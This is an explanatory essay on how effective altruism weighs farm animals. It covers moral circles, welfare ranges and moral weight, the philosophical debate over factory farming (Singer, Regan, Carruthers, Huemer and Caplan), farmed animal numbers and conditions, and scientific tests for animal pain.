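# Farm Animals, Moral Weight and the Moral Circle in Effective Altruism

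## What are moral circles and moral weights?

Effective altruism is a movement and research programme that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its members think factory farming is among the largest moral harms in the world. Factory farming means raising animals at high density and low cost, usually indoors and in confinement. The usual example is a caged laying hen, which has about 0.07 square metres to itself, according to *Factory farming*, a profile by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours. That is slightly larger than a sheet of A4 paper.

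That view holds only if farm animals are in the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests count. Each animal must also have enough moral weight, the amount its interests count, for their numbers to add up to something large.

### Comparing causes

Effective altruists try to compare causes by how much good an extra dollar or year of work would do in each, whereas most donors pick a cause they care about and then, perhaps, look for a good charity within it. 80,000 Hours writes in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* that the world's poorest people are about 20 times worse off than people on the US poverty line, and that someone who picks the most cost-effective ways of helping them can have over 100 times the impact of someone who works on social issues in a rich country. If the difference is anywhere near that large, the choice of cause matters more than most of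 what a donor decides afterwards.

Coefficient Giving (2025), a large funder in this tradition, screens causes on importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it receives) and tractability (how much additional money could achieve). Within a cause, it then looks for the most impact per dollar. Lead poisoning did well on all three criteria. It accounts for around a million deaths a year, yet it received only $10–15 million a year in philanthropic funding, under 1% of what went to tuberculosis or malaria. There was also evidence that the problem could be reduced. After researchers found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric and the food authority acted, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%.

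Comparisons between human health programmes are manageable because they share a common unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy human life lost to illness or death. Dying ten years early counts as ten DALYs, and living ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of full health counts as two. A funder can therefore compare a malaria programme with a lead programme by how many DALYs each averts for the money.

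No such unit already existed for hens. The neglect of farm animals is easy to show. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) put annual spending on the problem at about $410 million, and global climate finance at more than 3,000 times that. Importance is much harder to measure, because "how many individuals, and how deeply" can't be compared across species until someone expresses a hen's suffering in human terms.

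### Singer's expanding circle

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society considers morally. A person's circle is small if they would go to great trouble for relatives but none for strangers, and large if they object to cruelty to any animal. The idea predates effective altruism. The historian W. E. H. Lecky described benevolence as extending first to the family, then to a class, a nation and all humanity, and finally affecting how people treat animals. Singer (1981) used Lecky's passage as the epigraph to *The Expanding Circle* and set out to explain why the circle should expand.

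Peter Singer, an Australian moral philosopher, starts from the fact that humans live in groups and have to justify their conduct to one another. "It benefits me" does not justify an action to the group, since everyone else could say the same. Anyone who reasons ethically within a group therefore has to give their own interests no more weight than the similar interests of others. They can then ask why the interests of their own society should outweigh those of another. "Because it is mine" is not enough, since the group has already rejected that answer from individuals. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because a person may step on meaning to go a few metres and find it hard to get off before the top.

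In his historical cases, people stop widening their moral concern early and later resume. Plato argued that Greeks at war should stop enslaving other Greeks and razing their houses, but he accepted their doing both to non-Greeks. The French state used to confiscate the property of foreigners who died in France. The revolutionary assembly abolished the practice in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood, but the Napoleonic Code soon limited the exemption to citizens of countries that treated French citizens the same way. France removed this limit in 1819.

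Singer thinks the same reasoning extends beyond humans. He argues that the circle can justifiably stop expanding only once it includes everyone whose welfare our actions can affect, meaning every being that can feel pleasure or pain. He says "most" animals rather than all because it becomes doubtful somewhere around oysters whether animals feel anything.

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as the pain a dog feels when it burns its paw. A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. A baby is a moral patient even though it has no duties to anyone, whereas a car is not, because scratching it wrongs the owner rather than the car. Speciesism is giving less weight to a being's interests merely because of its species, for example by caring only about a dog's suffering while accepting that a pig would suffer equally from the same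 injury. Singer holds that speciesism is as arbitrary as racism. His escalator argument rules out favouring one's own kind merely because it is one's own. Whether there are better reasons for doing so, and whether the moral circle has in fact grown, are separate questions.

### Inside the circle, and still counting for little

Moral concern usually comes in degrees, but a moral circle shows only whether a being is inside or outside it. In *Moral circles*, a piece for the research group Convergence Analysis, MichaelA (2020) imagines Bob, who cares about both humans and other animals but cares more about humans. Knowing that animals are inside Bob's circle tells us almost nothing about what he would give up for them.

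MichaelA distinguishes at least three reasons Bob might care less about a cow than about a person. Bob might believe that a cow's life gets neither as good nor as bad as a person's. He might believe that the same amount of welfare matters less when a cow has it. Or he might be less sure that the cow is conscious, though that doubt is more natural about an ant. A drawing of his moral circle could show degrees of concern with shading, dark for full concern and paler further out, instead of a single line.

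Moral distance also has more than one dimension. One person may care about every animal alive today but hardly at all about beings who will live in a thousand years, while another cares about all humans who will ever live but about no animals. Neither circle is larger in any useful sense. A circle can also leave out some beings while including others usually thought of as more distant. MichaelA describes a hypothetical animal advocate who includes hens but excludes criminals.

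Singer asks us to give equal weight to the similar interests of everyone inside the moral circle, above all the interest in avoiding pain. He says explicitly that a human and a mouse need not receive the same treatment and that their lives need not be of equal value, since humans have interests in ideas, education and their future plans that a mouse cannot have. So much of the apparent disagreement between Singer and someone who says "of course a person matters more than a mouse" may not be real, depending on what that person means.

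### Three questions that people run together

Someone who says "a chicken matters less than a human" may be answering any of three questions: whether a chicken matters at all, how much welfare it can have, or whether a given amount of welfare counts for as much in a chicken as in a human.

Most writers in this field think that whether a chicken matters at all depends on whether it is sentient, and often the best answer is a probability. Someone might be nearly certain that pigs are sentient, fairly confident that fish are, and close to undecided about shrimp. That person could still think that shrimp's pain, if they feel any, is important.

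How much welfare a chicken can have depends on what welfare is. Broadly, it is how well or badly a life goes for the one living it, so a hen with a broken keel bone is, other things equal, worse off than one without. According to hedonism, welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experience, so a caged hen who cannot build a nest is worse off to the extent that this feels bad to her. Other theories count the frustrated desire itself as a loss, or include goods such as friendship and knowledge, some of which a hen may be unable to have.

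The welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare an individual can have at a time, usually stated as a share of the human range. If the gap between a pig's best and worst possible welfare were half the human gap, its welfare range would be 0.5. Capacity for welfare is the welfare range multiplied by lifespan, so an animal that lives ten years has five times the capacity of one that has the same range but lives two. Some authors use "capacity for welfare" to mean the range alone. The range is the figure to use for an hour of pain, since lifespan matters only when comparing whole lives.

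The remaining question is about value rather than animals' minds. Unitarianism is the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Hierarchicalism is the view that the same amount of welfare counts for more in some beings than in others. If a man and a mouse feel exactly the same pain for the same time, a unitarian says the two pains are equally bad, while a hierarchicalist can say the man's is worse. Singer is a unitarian, and the philosopher Shelly Kagan is the best-known defender of hierarchicalism.

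A moral weight is the factor that converts a benefit to an animal into an equivalent benefit to a human. With a weight of 0.1, it takes ten animals to match one person who receives a benefit of the same relative size. Writers do not always say which of the three answers they have packed into the number. MichaelA notes that "moral weight" can refer to capacity for welfare, to moral status (how much a being's welfare matters) or to a mixture, and suggests an "expected" version that multiplies both by the probability that the being matters at all:

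expected moral weight = probability of mattering × welfare range × moral status

Suppose, using invented numbers, that human welfare runs from −100 to +100 and a hen's from −30 to +30. The hen's welfare range is then 60/200, or 0.3 of a human's. If leaving a cage raises her welfare by a tenth of her range, she gains 6 points, while a person who gained a tenth of the human range would gain 20. A unitarian who is certain that hens are sentient gives the hen a moral weight of 0.3, so between three and four hens leaving cages would matter as much as the one person's gain. A unitarian who puts the chance of hen sentience at 80% multiplies 0.3 by 0.8 and gets 0.24. A hierarchicalist who also puts the chance at 80%, but counts a point of hen welfare as worth half a point of human welfare, gets 0.12 and would need between eight and nine hens.

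If we compare whole lives, and the hen could live eight years and the person eighty, her capacity for welfare is 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03 of the human figure. She therefore counts for a tenth as much in a comparison of whole lives as in a comparison of a day of pain. A small welfare range doesn't make every harm to an animal small. A hen near the bottom of her range may be far worse off than a person with a mild headache, because the range limits how well or badly off she can be without determining how she is at a given moment.

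Keeping the parts separate guards against discounting an animal twice. People can easily discount a chicken because its brain is simple, then discount it again because it is "only a chicken", without noticing that the second discount needs its own reason. The parts also call for different evidence. Biology and behaviour bear on sentience and the welfare range, but no experiment could settle whether unitarianism is true. The research organisation Rethink Priorities set out to estimate the welfare range in its Moral Weight Project.

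A low moral weight does not by itself defeat the case for helping farm animals, because that weight is multiplied by the number of animals. 80,000 Hours thinks it reasonable to give animals significantly less weight than humans, but still concludes that the scale of the suffering is extreme.

### How farm animals became a cause

Singer's *Animal Liberation* appeared in 1975, more than thirty years before effective altruism had a name. According to *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, that book and his 1972 essay on famine relief inspired many of the movement's early followers. The Oxford philosophers Will MacAskill and Toby Ord founded two of its first organisations, Giving What We Can in 2009 and 80,000 Hours in 2011.

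An animal branch followed almost at once, when Animal Charity Evaluators began in 2012 as Effective Animal Activism, a division of 80,000 Hours. Its founder, Eitan Fischer, had noticed that nobody offered donors evidence-based advice on which animal charities achieve the most. The organization took its present name in 2013, after merging with the charity Justice for Animals. It still reviews charities, and *Announcing the Charities Under Evaluation in 2026* (Mak, 2026) presented that year's candidates in June.

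Open Philanthropy brought larger sums. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In September 2015, Open Philanthropy hired Lewis Bollard, a lawyer by training, from the Humane Society of the United States to lead its work on animals in industrial agriculture. Karnofsky (2015), in *Incoming Program Officer*, recalls that the interview process included an argument over whether to press companies or persuade the public, and that both sides shifted somewhat. The stated aim was to reduce animal suffering as much as possible, which would sometimes mean pushing for better conditions and not only for less meat.

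Open Philanthropy's first farm animal welfare grants went to speeding up cage-free reforms, according to Sentience Conference's *The Open Philanthropy Project and Farm Animal Welfare*. These reforms are the standard example of a corporate campaign, which puts organised pressure on food companies to adopt a welfare standard, such as buying only cage-free eggs. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. By its own count, its work has improved the lives of over 3 billion farm animals, mostly through such corporate commitments. Coefficient Giving's *Farm Animal Welfare* lists the current programme's other areas as standards for farmed fish, research into humane technology, advocacy in emerging economies and alternatives to animal products.

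80,000 Hours moved factory farming up among its top problems in October 2024, roughly level with smaller existential risks such as nuclear war and below the risks from AI. The following year it merged its separate categories into one ranking, as explained in its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025). Factory farming is still on the list, above global health and climate change. Its position is now based mainly on older research, because 80,000 Hours decided in April 2025 to focus on advanced AI and no longer actively investigates unrelated problems.

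Bollard wrote in an August 2026 newsletter that people newly rich from the AI industry had already given tens of millions of dollars that year to help factory-farmed animals, and that many planned to give much more. Beyond Cage Free's *An action plan for a plant based future* (2026) quotes the newsletter.

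## Why call factory farming a serious moral wrong?

The usual argument does not depend on an exact moral weight for a chicken or a pig. It has four premises:

1. Suffering is bad for whoever suffers.
2. A being's species is not, by itself, a reason to count its suffering for less.
3. Factory farming causes intense suffering on a vast scale.
4. What people gain from factory farming is small by comparison.

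The conclusion that factory farming is a serious wrong depends on one more premise, that nobody should cause a huge amount of something bad for a fairly small benefit. The philosopher Michael Huemer states this premise in *Debate*, an exchange in the magazine Reason.

The claims about suffering, species and causing large harms for small gains are moral, so studying animals cannot establish them. The claim about farms is empirical, and it would be false if chickens felt nothing or if most of them lived well. In *Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals*, John and Sebo (2020) estimate that the food system harms over 100 billion domesticated animals a year, so how well each of them lives matters a great deal.

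How much people enjoy meat, and how much they would miss it if they ate something else, are matters of fact, but calling that gain small compared with the suffering is a value judgement. A reader objected to Huemer that the price of steak shows meat is more than a minor benefit. Huemer replied by imagining a man who tortures and kills people for $200 each. Most of us would say the man did it for a minor benefit, and $200 is probably more than most people would pay for the meat of a whole animal. The example shows that a benefit people willingly pay for can still be minor compared with the harm, though it is persuasive partly because the victims are human.

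Even the claim that suffering is bad is disputed. The economist Bryan Caplan objects on Econlib that it is good for a serial killer to suffer. He may be right, but his objection doesn't apply to caged hens, which have done nothing to deserve their suffering.

This argument doesn't require utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever produces the best total balance of satisfaction over frustration. Readers could reasonably suspect that it does, since about two-thirds of effective altruists in a 2017 survey cited by John and Sebo accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the wider family of theories that judge acts entirely by their consequences. But someone can accept every premise above and still refuse to kill one person to save five, put their own children first, or deny any duty to do as much good as possible. The argument condemns some harms without permitting anyone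 to be harmed for the sake of a larger total.

### Equal consideration, and the humans who test it

The premise about species is the most disputed. Singer defends it with his principle of equal consideration of interests, which gives similar interests equal weight. The principle doesn't require equal treatment, but it does imply that if a pig is in worse pain than a person and there is only one dose of painkiller, the pig should get it. The case against factory farming doesn't need such a strong principle, since someone could think a pig's pain matters much less than a person's and still think it matters too much to cause for slightly cheaper pork.

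Singer starts from equality among humans. People differ enormously in intelligence and strength, so their equality can't rest on equal ability. *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, a critical article on Singer, explains that he bases every human's right to equal consideration on the capacity to suffer, which all humans have. By the same reasoning, animals that can suffer are entitled to equal consideration too. Huemer makes the same point with a case from his former colleague David Barnett. Two people have headaches, and there is one aspirin. Hardly anyone thinks it should go to the person with the higher IQ on the grounds that a clever person's headache is worse.

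Newborn babies lack reason, language and self-awareness, and so do some people with very severe cognitive disabilities. Torturing them for a small benefit would still be monstrous, so a pig's lack of these capacities can't justify doing the same to it. Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases. The name is unfortunate because it describes people as marginal, and some disability scholars find the comparison itself offensive.

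This inconsistency exists in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* compares the rules for medical research on primates with those for research on people who cannot consent. Scientists may run painful and often lethal experiments on primates if the results could benefit human health enough. But they may enrol a person who cannot consent in potentially harmful research only if that person is likely to benefit and the risk is negligible. This holds even if the person understands the research no better than a chimpanzee would.

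The philosopher Eva Kittay doubts that we have reason to assume any human being completely lacks the relevant capacities. Jeff McMahan replies that fetal and infant brains develop gradually, so in some people development very probably stopped before the capacities appeared. The argument doesn't depend on who is right, because newborns also lack these capacities, though they have a future that a pig lacks.

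One could, in principle, be consistent by treating the disabled people worse instead of the pigs better. The argument relies on our being more certain that this would be wrong than we are of any theory about reason and language. The philosophers Curtis and Vehmas use the same kind of certainty to defend the traditional view. They say we are more certain that all humans are one another's equals, and superior to animals, than we are of any argument to the contrary. But a person can be certain that all humans are equals and still be unsure whether they are superior to animals.

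Another reply is that a being's moral status depends on what is normal for its kind. Humans normally reason and pigs do not, so a baby or a disabled adult has the status of a reasoner and a pig doesn't. This view has some merit. If a pill could give ordinary human intelligence either to a pig or to a disabled person with a pig's abilities, many people would feel that the person had the better claim, because the pill would cure the person's disability but merely enhance a healthy pig. But that intuition concerns who has suffered a loss, and it doesn't show that the pig's burns or broken bones hurt less or matter less.

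Caplan holds a version of this view in which suffering counts for much more in beings who will normally become intelligent than in beings who never will. Huemer objects in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value* that this has a strange implication: how bad your pain is now depends on what happens later, or on what usually happens to others like you.

Explaining why humans are special does not by itself justify factory farming. Many philosophers treat full moral status as a threshold above which everyone has a set of strong rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that beings below the threshold may still have some rights. Kagan ranks animals below people but still thinks our present treatment of them is a moral atrocity. To rebut the argument against factory farming, a critic has to show that animals' suffering counts for almost nothing, not just that it counts for less.

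### Could animals have no claims at all?

In *The Animals Issue*, Peter Carruthers argues that animल suffering makes no direct moral claim on us, even though he grants that most animals have beliefs and desires and assumes, for the sake of argument, that their pain is as conscious as ours.

Carruthers's theory is contractualism, on which moral rules are the ones that rational agents would agree on to govern their behaviour. He counts agents as rational if they can follow universal rules and think about what would happen if most people obeyed them. In John Rawls's version, the agents choose out of self-interest without knowing who they will turn out to be. In T. M. Scanlon's, they know who they are but want free agreement above all, and each can veto a rule that they could reasonably reject. In both versions, Carruthers bars the agents from bringing moral beliefs to the discussion because,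 on this theory, their agreement creates morality.

Babies can't take part in the agreement either, so Carruthers appeals to social stability to protect them. People love their infants and ageing parents as deeply as they care about anything. If a state could use babies in painful experiments and then compensate the parents, families would fight back. Rational agents would foresee this and give every human moral standing. Carruthers thinks this reasoning fails for animals. Animal liberationists may turn violent too, but they act on moral beliefs, which the agents must set aside. Attachment to pets may not be universal, rarely goes as deep, and would protect dogs and cats rather than hens.

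Carruthers argues that teenagers who soak a cat in kerosene and set it alight act wrongly because of what the act reveals about them. It is cruel, and cruelty is a vice because cruel people are likely to be cruel to other people. He rejects the explanation that such acts are wrong because they upset animal lovers. In his example, a rich woman named Astrid leaves Earth for ever in a private rocket and, out of boredom, uses her cat as a dartboard. She acts wrongly even though no one will ever find out.

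Carruthers admits that this depends on culture. On his account, someone who slowly strangles a dog to improve the taste of its meat shows no cruelty if their culture doesn't connect attitudes to animals with attitudes to people. That is hard to believe, since the dog suffers just as much in any culture. It is also odd that he gives babies full standing only because of what their relatives would otherwise do. A baby whose family would take the compensation is protected only because other families wouldn't.

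The philosopher Alastair Norcross argues that the well-known contract theories beg the question against animals, and Carruthers's own text gives some support to the charge. Carruthers says Rawls's agents may know that they are human, but not their race or sex, because the theory hides only what people widely agree is morally irrelevant, and they don't agree that species is. So the theorist has already taken a view on species before the agents agree on anything. Carruthers thinks Scanlon's version avoids this problem, because women would veto a rule favouring men, whereas pigs can't veto anything. But this assumes that only those who can veto rules have moral claims, which is the point in dispute.

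### Regan's different objection to farming

Tom Regan also thinks factory farming is wrong, but suffering is not his main reason. In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (1985) objects that utilitarians treat individuals like cups, valuing the pleasure and frustration they contain but not the individuals themselves. He imagines murdering his rich, disagreeable Aunt Bea for her money and giving much of it to a children's hospital. If no one finds out and enough children benefit, utilitarianism seems to justify the murder.

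Regan argues instead that we all have equal inherent value, which doesn't depend on our usefulness to anyone. He thinks we have this value because each of us is the "subject of a life", a conscious creature that wants, believes, remembers and expects things, and whose life can go well or badly for it. He says the farm animals that people eat are subjects of a life too, so they have the same right not to be treated as resources.

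For Regan, therefore, no benefit to others, including people's enjoyment of meat, could justify factory farming. He would like veal calves to have more space, straw and company, but he thinks such reforms leave the basic wrong untouched, and he calls for the end of all commercial animal agriculture. On his view, the cage-free campaigns that some effective altruists fund make the institution less cruel but leave it unjust.

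Regan also uses the argument from marginal cases, claiming that if a disabled child has inherent value, a pig with similar abilities must have it too. Anyone who resisted that argument earlier will resist it here. His test is also more demanding than sentience, because it requires an animal to remember and expect things. That is easier to believe of a pig than of a shrimp, but a shrimp in pain would still suffer. Regan's argument and the argument from suffering lead to different conclusions mainly about farms where animals live well and die painlessly, and the typical chicken shed is very far from that.

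### Huemer and Caplan

Caplan, who teaches at George Mason University, has been arguing with Huemer about animals since 2016. Caplan (2016) began with insects, which people kill constantly without remorse. He wanted Huemer to concede that it is sometimes fine to cause immense pain for a minor gain, and that the victim's low intelligence is a large part of the reason. Huemer (2016) denied that killing insects is comparable to factory farming, and has since said that they almost certainly feel no pain.

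In 2021, while discussing Huemer's book *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, Caplan questioned Huemer's method. Huemer had written elsewhere that ethics should begin with judgements about particular cases and then look for theories that fit them. Caplan says that nearly everyone's particular judgements give animals close to zero weight, and that Huemer rejects these judgements in favour of a sweeping principle. Suppose someone can build a swimming pool only by bulldozing a den of mice, who will suffer horribly. If the principle forbids the pool, Caplan thinks we should give up the principle. It doesn't trouble him that meat eaters defend themselves so badly, since people also flounder when asked to prove that they exist.

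Huemer says he would move the mice first. In his last post in Econlib's *Knowledge, Reality, and Value* series, Caplan says he means a more ordinary case, in which the mice lose their home and slowly starve, and the builder can't easily find the den. Most people would probably build the pool. But one den of mice isn't enormous suffering, so building the pool doesn't clearly violate Huemer's principle. And a builder who would spend ten minutes moving a nest he happened to find gives the mice some weight.

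The argument may hold even if animals have only a little moral weight. If each of 100 billion animals counted for a thousandth of a person, a year of farming would be as bad as treating 100 million people in the same way. If each counted for a millionth, it would still be as bad as treating 100,000 people that way. These weights are only illustrations, but they show how close to zero Caplan has to set an animal's weight to deny that factory farming is a serious wrong.

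*The Huemer Graph* plots the view that Huemer thinks Caplan needs. On this view, as intelligence rises, the badness of a pain stays almost flat until somewhere between a cow and a typical human, where it rises about a millionfold. It then flattens again, so that Einstein's pain is not vastly worse than anyone else's and superintelligent aliens would not be permitted to torture us for fun. Huemer remarks that the jump conveniently comes after all the animals we like to eat and before any of us. In *Yet Another Reply to Huemer on the Ethical Treatment of Animals*, Caplan accepts the graph as a description of his view, though he thinks cows are so far below us in intelligence that even a straight line might give similar results.

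Caplan finds it obvious that intelligence matters a great deal morally. He points out that Star Wars audiences mind the killing of Ewoks, who are intelligent, much more than the killing of banthas, which are just animals. Huemer answers that his argument is about suffering, and that many of the same viewers would object to torturing a bantha. He also imagines a hospital that runs out of anaesthetic and instead offers patients a drug that makes them temporarily stupid. The patients would still feel every cut, and it would not comfort them to be told that their pain hardly counted while the drug lasted.

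Huemer suggests a better theory, that simpler animals may be less conscious of their pain, which would make it less bad. A cow's pain might then matter less than a person's, though surely not a million times less. Caplan doubts that simpler animals are less conscious of their pain, because a more intelligent creature's attention is more likely to wander from its body. If he is right, the most natural explanation of why intelligence would matter at all is weaker.

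Huemer thinks that when a principle conflicts with a judgement, we should sometimes follow the principle, particularly if it is plausible in itself and we have reason to think the judgement is biased. For example, people tend to feel that foreign imports harm their country, and an economist's argument can rightly change their minds. Judgements about meat have obvious sources of bias: we like eating it, the people around us do too, and it is unpleasant to think that we are taking part in an atrocity.

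Caplan replies that the same accusation would prove too much, since it would apply equally to people who deny that they must give all their spare money to the poor or have as many children as possible. He says he has tried to correct for his own bias and still finds that animals barely matter. He is right that a belief isn't false just because it suits the believer, but self-interest does make the belief weaker evidence, and Caplan relies mostly on the belief being widespread. Only 10% of respondents to his poll said he was definitely wrong that suffering matters much more in beings who normally become intelligent, but most respondents presumably eat meat, so the poll has the same weakness.

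Huemer imagines a slave owner who defends slavery in Caplan's way, by saying that white people are more intelligent, that intelligence just does matter, and that most people he knows agree. Caplan had answered an earlier version, about skin colour, by saying that mental traits affect moral value and physical ones don't. That reply doesn't work here, because intelligence is a mental trait. The slave owner is wrong about the facts, but he would be no more entitled to beat people if he were right. The example shows that a popular and profitable judgement can be terribly mistaken, though not that the judgement about animals is mistaken.

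Adelstein adds in *Bryan Caplan Replied To Me On Bugs* that people formed many of their judgements without knowing the relevant facts. If we discovered that every square inch of wall in the world was in agony, it would be silly to reply that building houses is obviously fine, because that seemed obvious only when we thought walls felt nothing. Similarly, someone who has never learned how farms keep chickens hasn't really judged whether keeping them that way is acceptable.

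Caplan also doubts that vegetarians believe what they say. He asks why they would have dinner with meat eaters if meat eaters are as bad as Huemer claims. Huemer answers that Thomas Jefferson condemned slavery while owning slaves, and that Jefferson's inconsistency did not justify slavery.

A fairer test is what people think when they have nothing to gain from the answer. People were outraged when the American football player Michael Vick ran a dog-fighting ring, and he went to prison for it. They are horrified by a burning cat. Caplan's near-zero weights appear mainly when people want a meal, a house or a pool, as we would expect if self-interest were distorting their judgement. Affection also distorts judgement, and people feel more of it for dogs and cats than for chickens, so we can't use these reactions to work out how much a chicken matters. But the reactions make it hard to believe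 that almost everyone thinks animal suffering matters very little.

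## What do farm animals feel, and how badly do they fare?

The case against factory farming depends on the claim that farms cause intense suffering to an enormous number of animals. It is easier to check how many animals there are than how much they suffer.

### Killed each year, alive today

*Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (Faunalytics, 2026) puts the number of land animals killed for food in 2024 at 87.9 billion, using data that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) gathers from governments. The total rose 1.85% from 2023, about twice as fast as the human population grew. Most of the animals were chickens. The title of Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered* gives the average rates for 2022.

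FAO records fish and shrimp only by weight, so researchers estimate their numbers by dividing the tonnage by the typical weight of one animal. Using this method, Fishcount estimates that farms killed 133 billion fish in 2022. *Shrimp* (Romero Waldhorn and Autric, 2022) estimates that farms killed 440 billion shrimp in 2020. Both estimates have wide ranges and exclude animals caught in the wild. *Review of Global Egg Production 2023* (Compassion in Food Business, 2023) gives a world flock of 7.9 billion hens in 2020.

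| Group | Killed per year | Alive on farms at one time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broilers (chickens raised for meat) | 69 billion | 10 billion | 80,000 Hours |
| Laying hens | no separate count | 7.9 billion | Compassion in Food Business |
| Pigs | 1.5 billion | 1 billion | 80,000 Hours |
| Cattle | 0.3 billion | 1.5 billion | 80,000 Hours |
| Fish | 133 billion (86–181) | 100–180 billion | Fishcount for deaths, 80,000 Hours for living fish |
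| Shrimp | 440 billion (300–620) | 230 billion (150–370) | Romero Waldhorn and Autric |

The two columns differ because animals live for different lengths of time. The number alive at any moment is roughly the number killed in a year multiplied by the average lifespan in years. For example, Romero Waldhorn and Autric estimate that farms kill 360 billion whiteleg shrimp a year at an average age of 150 days, which implies about 150 billion alive at once. Adding the shrimp that die early brings this to 170 billion.

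The column for animals killed each year is the right one for suffering at slaughter, since each of them goes through it once, but the column for animals alive at any one time is better for the misery of daily life. Farms kill far more broilers than hens each year, yet the two groups are of similar size on any given day because a broiler may reach slaughter weight in five weeks, while a hen spends more than a year laying.

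None of these figures is exact. FAO data quoted in the comments on *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* by McKay and Shah (2025) put the world's living chickens at 27.2 billion in 2023, well above the roughly 18 billion that the table implies. FAO has also listed more laying hens than total chickens in Bangladesh. Slaughter counts leave out animals that die of disease or accidents before slaughter, as Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* notes. Among fish, these early deaths could number from 15 billion to a trillion a year, according to 80,000 Hours.

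The share of animals in factory farms is even less certain. Sentience Institute estimates it at 74% for land animals and nearly 100% for farmed fish, but the land figure relies heavily on an older source whose method is unclear. An error in that figure would change the estimated number of factory-farmed animals by billions, though most farmed animals would still be in factory farms.

### How farmers keep them

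Most of what follows comes from 80,000 Hours' account of farm conditions. The organization relied as far as possible on academic, industry and government sources, because advocates have an incentive to pick the worst cases.

A caged hen cannot flap her wings, forage or build a nest. Breeders have selected hens to lay so many eggs that their bones weaken, and the keel, or breastbone, often breaks. Some hens develop egg peritonitis, a painful and sometimes fatal infection that starts when an egg breaks inside the body. Compassion in Food Business estimates that 84.2% of the world's commercial hens live in cages, mostly barren ones. The United States has moved further away from cages than most countries. The Humane League's *The Tipping Point* (2025) reports that 45.7% of US hens lived outside cages in June 2025.

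Hens outside cages usually live in crowded indoor aviaries. They can move about, but keel fractures are still common, and hens in such large flocks wound and sometimes eat one another. To limit the damage, farmers slice off the tips of hens' beaks with a hot blade, usually without anaesthetic, as they also do to caged hens. Hatcheries kill the male chicks, which lay no eggs, by grinding them up.

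Broilers suffer mainly because they grow so heavy so quickly. Many have trouble walking, and fluid can build up in the abdomen and press on the organs. They stand and lie in their waste, which burns their feet and legs. Their parents have the same appetite but must live much longer, so farmers keep these breeding birds permanently hungry to stop them from growing too fat to breed. At slaughter, workers hang the birds upside down by the legs, often stun them in electrified water and then cut their throats. If the stunning and the cut both fail, the bird enters the scalding tank alive.

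Most broilers live loose in sheds, but China is an exception. *The 10 billion chickens you didn't know were living in cages*, written by animal advocates, estimates that about two-thirds of the 15 billion broilers China raises each year spend their lives in stacked wire cages.

Among pigs, breeding sows fare worst. Many spend pregnancy in gestation crates too narrow to turn around in, then move to farrowing crates that keep them from walking away from their piglets. Farmers inseminate them again soon after weaning. Workers commonly cut off piglets' tails, clip their teeth and castrate the males, all without anaesthetic. Cattle generally fare better, with 5 to 10 square metres each. But dairy farmers take calves from their mothers almost immediately after birth, and the two may call for each other for days or weeks. Workers also burn off calves' horn buds, often without pain relief.

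It is harder to say what makes a fish's life bad. Some species, for example, seem to prefer crowded conditions, partly because crowding reduces fighting over territory. Foul water, parasites and low oxygen are clearer reasons for concern, and slaughter is the clearest. Many fish suffocate in air over several minutes. Others lose consciousness slowly in ice slurry, and if workers take them out too soon, they can revive and be conscious when they are cut. Shrimp also die by suffocating or being crushed under other shrimp. On breeding farms, workers may cut, pinch or burn off a shrimp's eyestalks.

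All of this would be terrible for a person, but it does not follow that it is terrible for a shrimp.

### Testing for pain

A person with a severed spinal cord may pull a foot away from a pin without feeling anything. This is nociception, in which nerves detect harm and trigger a movement, and it can happen without pain. So a fish that thrashes on a hook might have only nociception. Conversely, a quiet sheep may be in agony. Rethink Priorities points out that prey animals have evolved to hide their injuries because predators prefer injured prey.

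Researchers therefore look for behaviour that would be hard to explain by reflex alone, and a theory of what pain is for suggests where to look. According to Rethink Priorities, many biologists think that pleasant and unpleasant feelings motivate animals, help them learn, and let them compare different needs on a single scale when making decisions. An animal that is both hungry and frightened, for example, could weigh its hunger against its fear. Pain is certainly useful to humans, since people born unable to feel it almost always die young.

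If animals feel pain, they should weigh avoiding it against their other needs. Millsopp and Laming (2008) gave goldfish electric shocks in the part of the tank where they fed. The fish made fewer attempts to feed as the shocks grew stronger, but more when they had gone longer without food. Elwood and Appel (2009) shocked hermit crabs inside their shells and found that the crabs were more likely to leave if the shell was of a species they liked less. A fixed reflex would not vary with hunger or the quality of a shell.

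Researchers have also tested whether lame or injured animals seek out painkillers. In an experiment by Danbury and colleagues (2000), broilers could choose between ordinary feed and feed containing the painkiller carprofen. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy birds, and the lamest ate the most. The biologist Lynne Sneddon injected zebrafish with acid and found that they chose a bare chamber with a painkiller in the water over the chamber with plants and gravel that they normally preferred. This is some of the most persuasive evidence available, because the animal gives up something it prefers to get relief, rather than just reacting to an injury.

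No single test can show that an animal feels pain. Learning is not proof, because when a rat's spinal cord is severed, the part below the cut can still learn to hold a leg up to avoid a shock, and hardly anyone thinks that part is in pain. Weighing one need against another is not proof either, since an engineer could build a robot that weighs battery charge against damage. Painkillers act on nociception as well as on pain, so a drug that restores normal behaviour might only have blocked the signal. The evidence is stronger when many such results are found together in an animal whose nervous system and evolutionary history resemble ours. This combined evidence is strong for pigs and chickens, reasonably good for fish and thin for shrimp.

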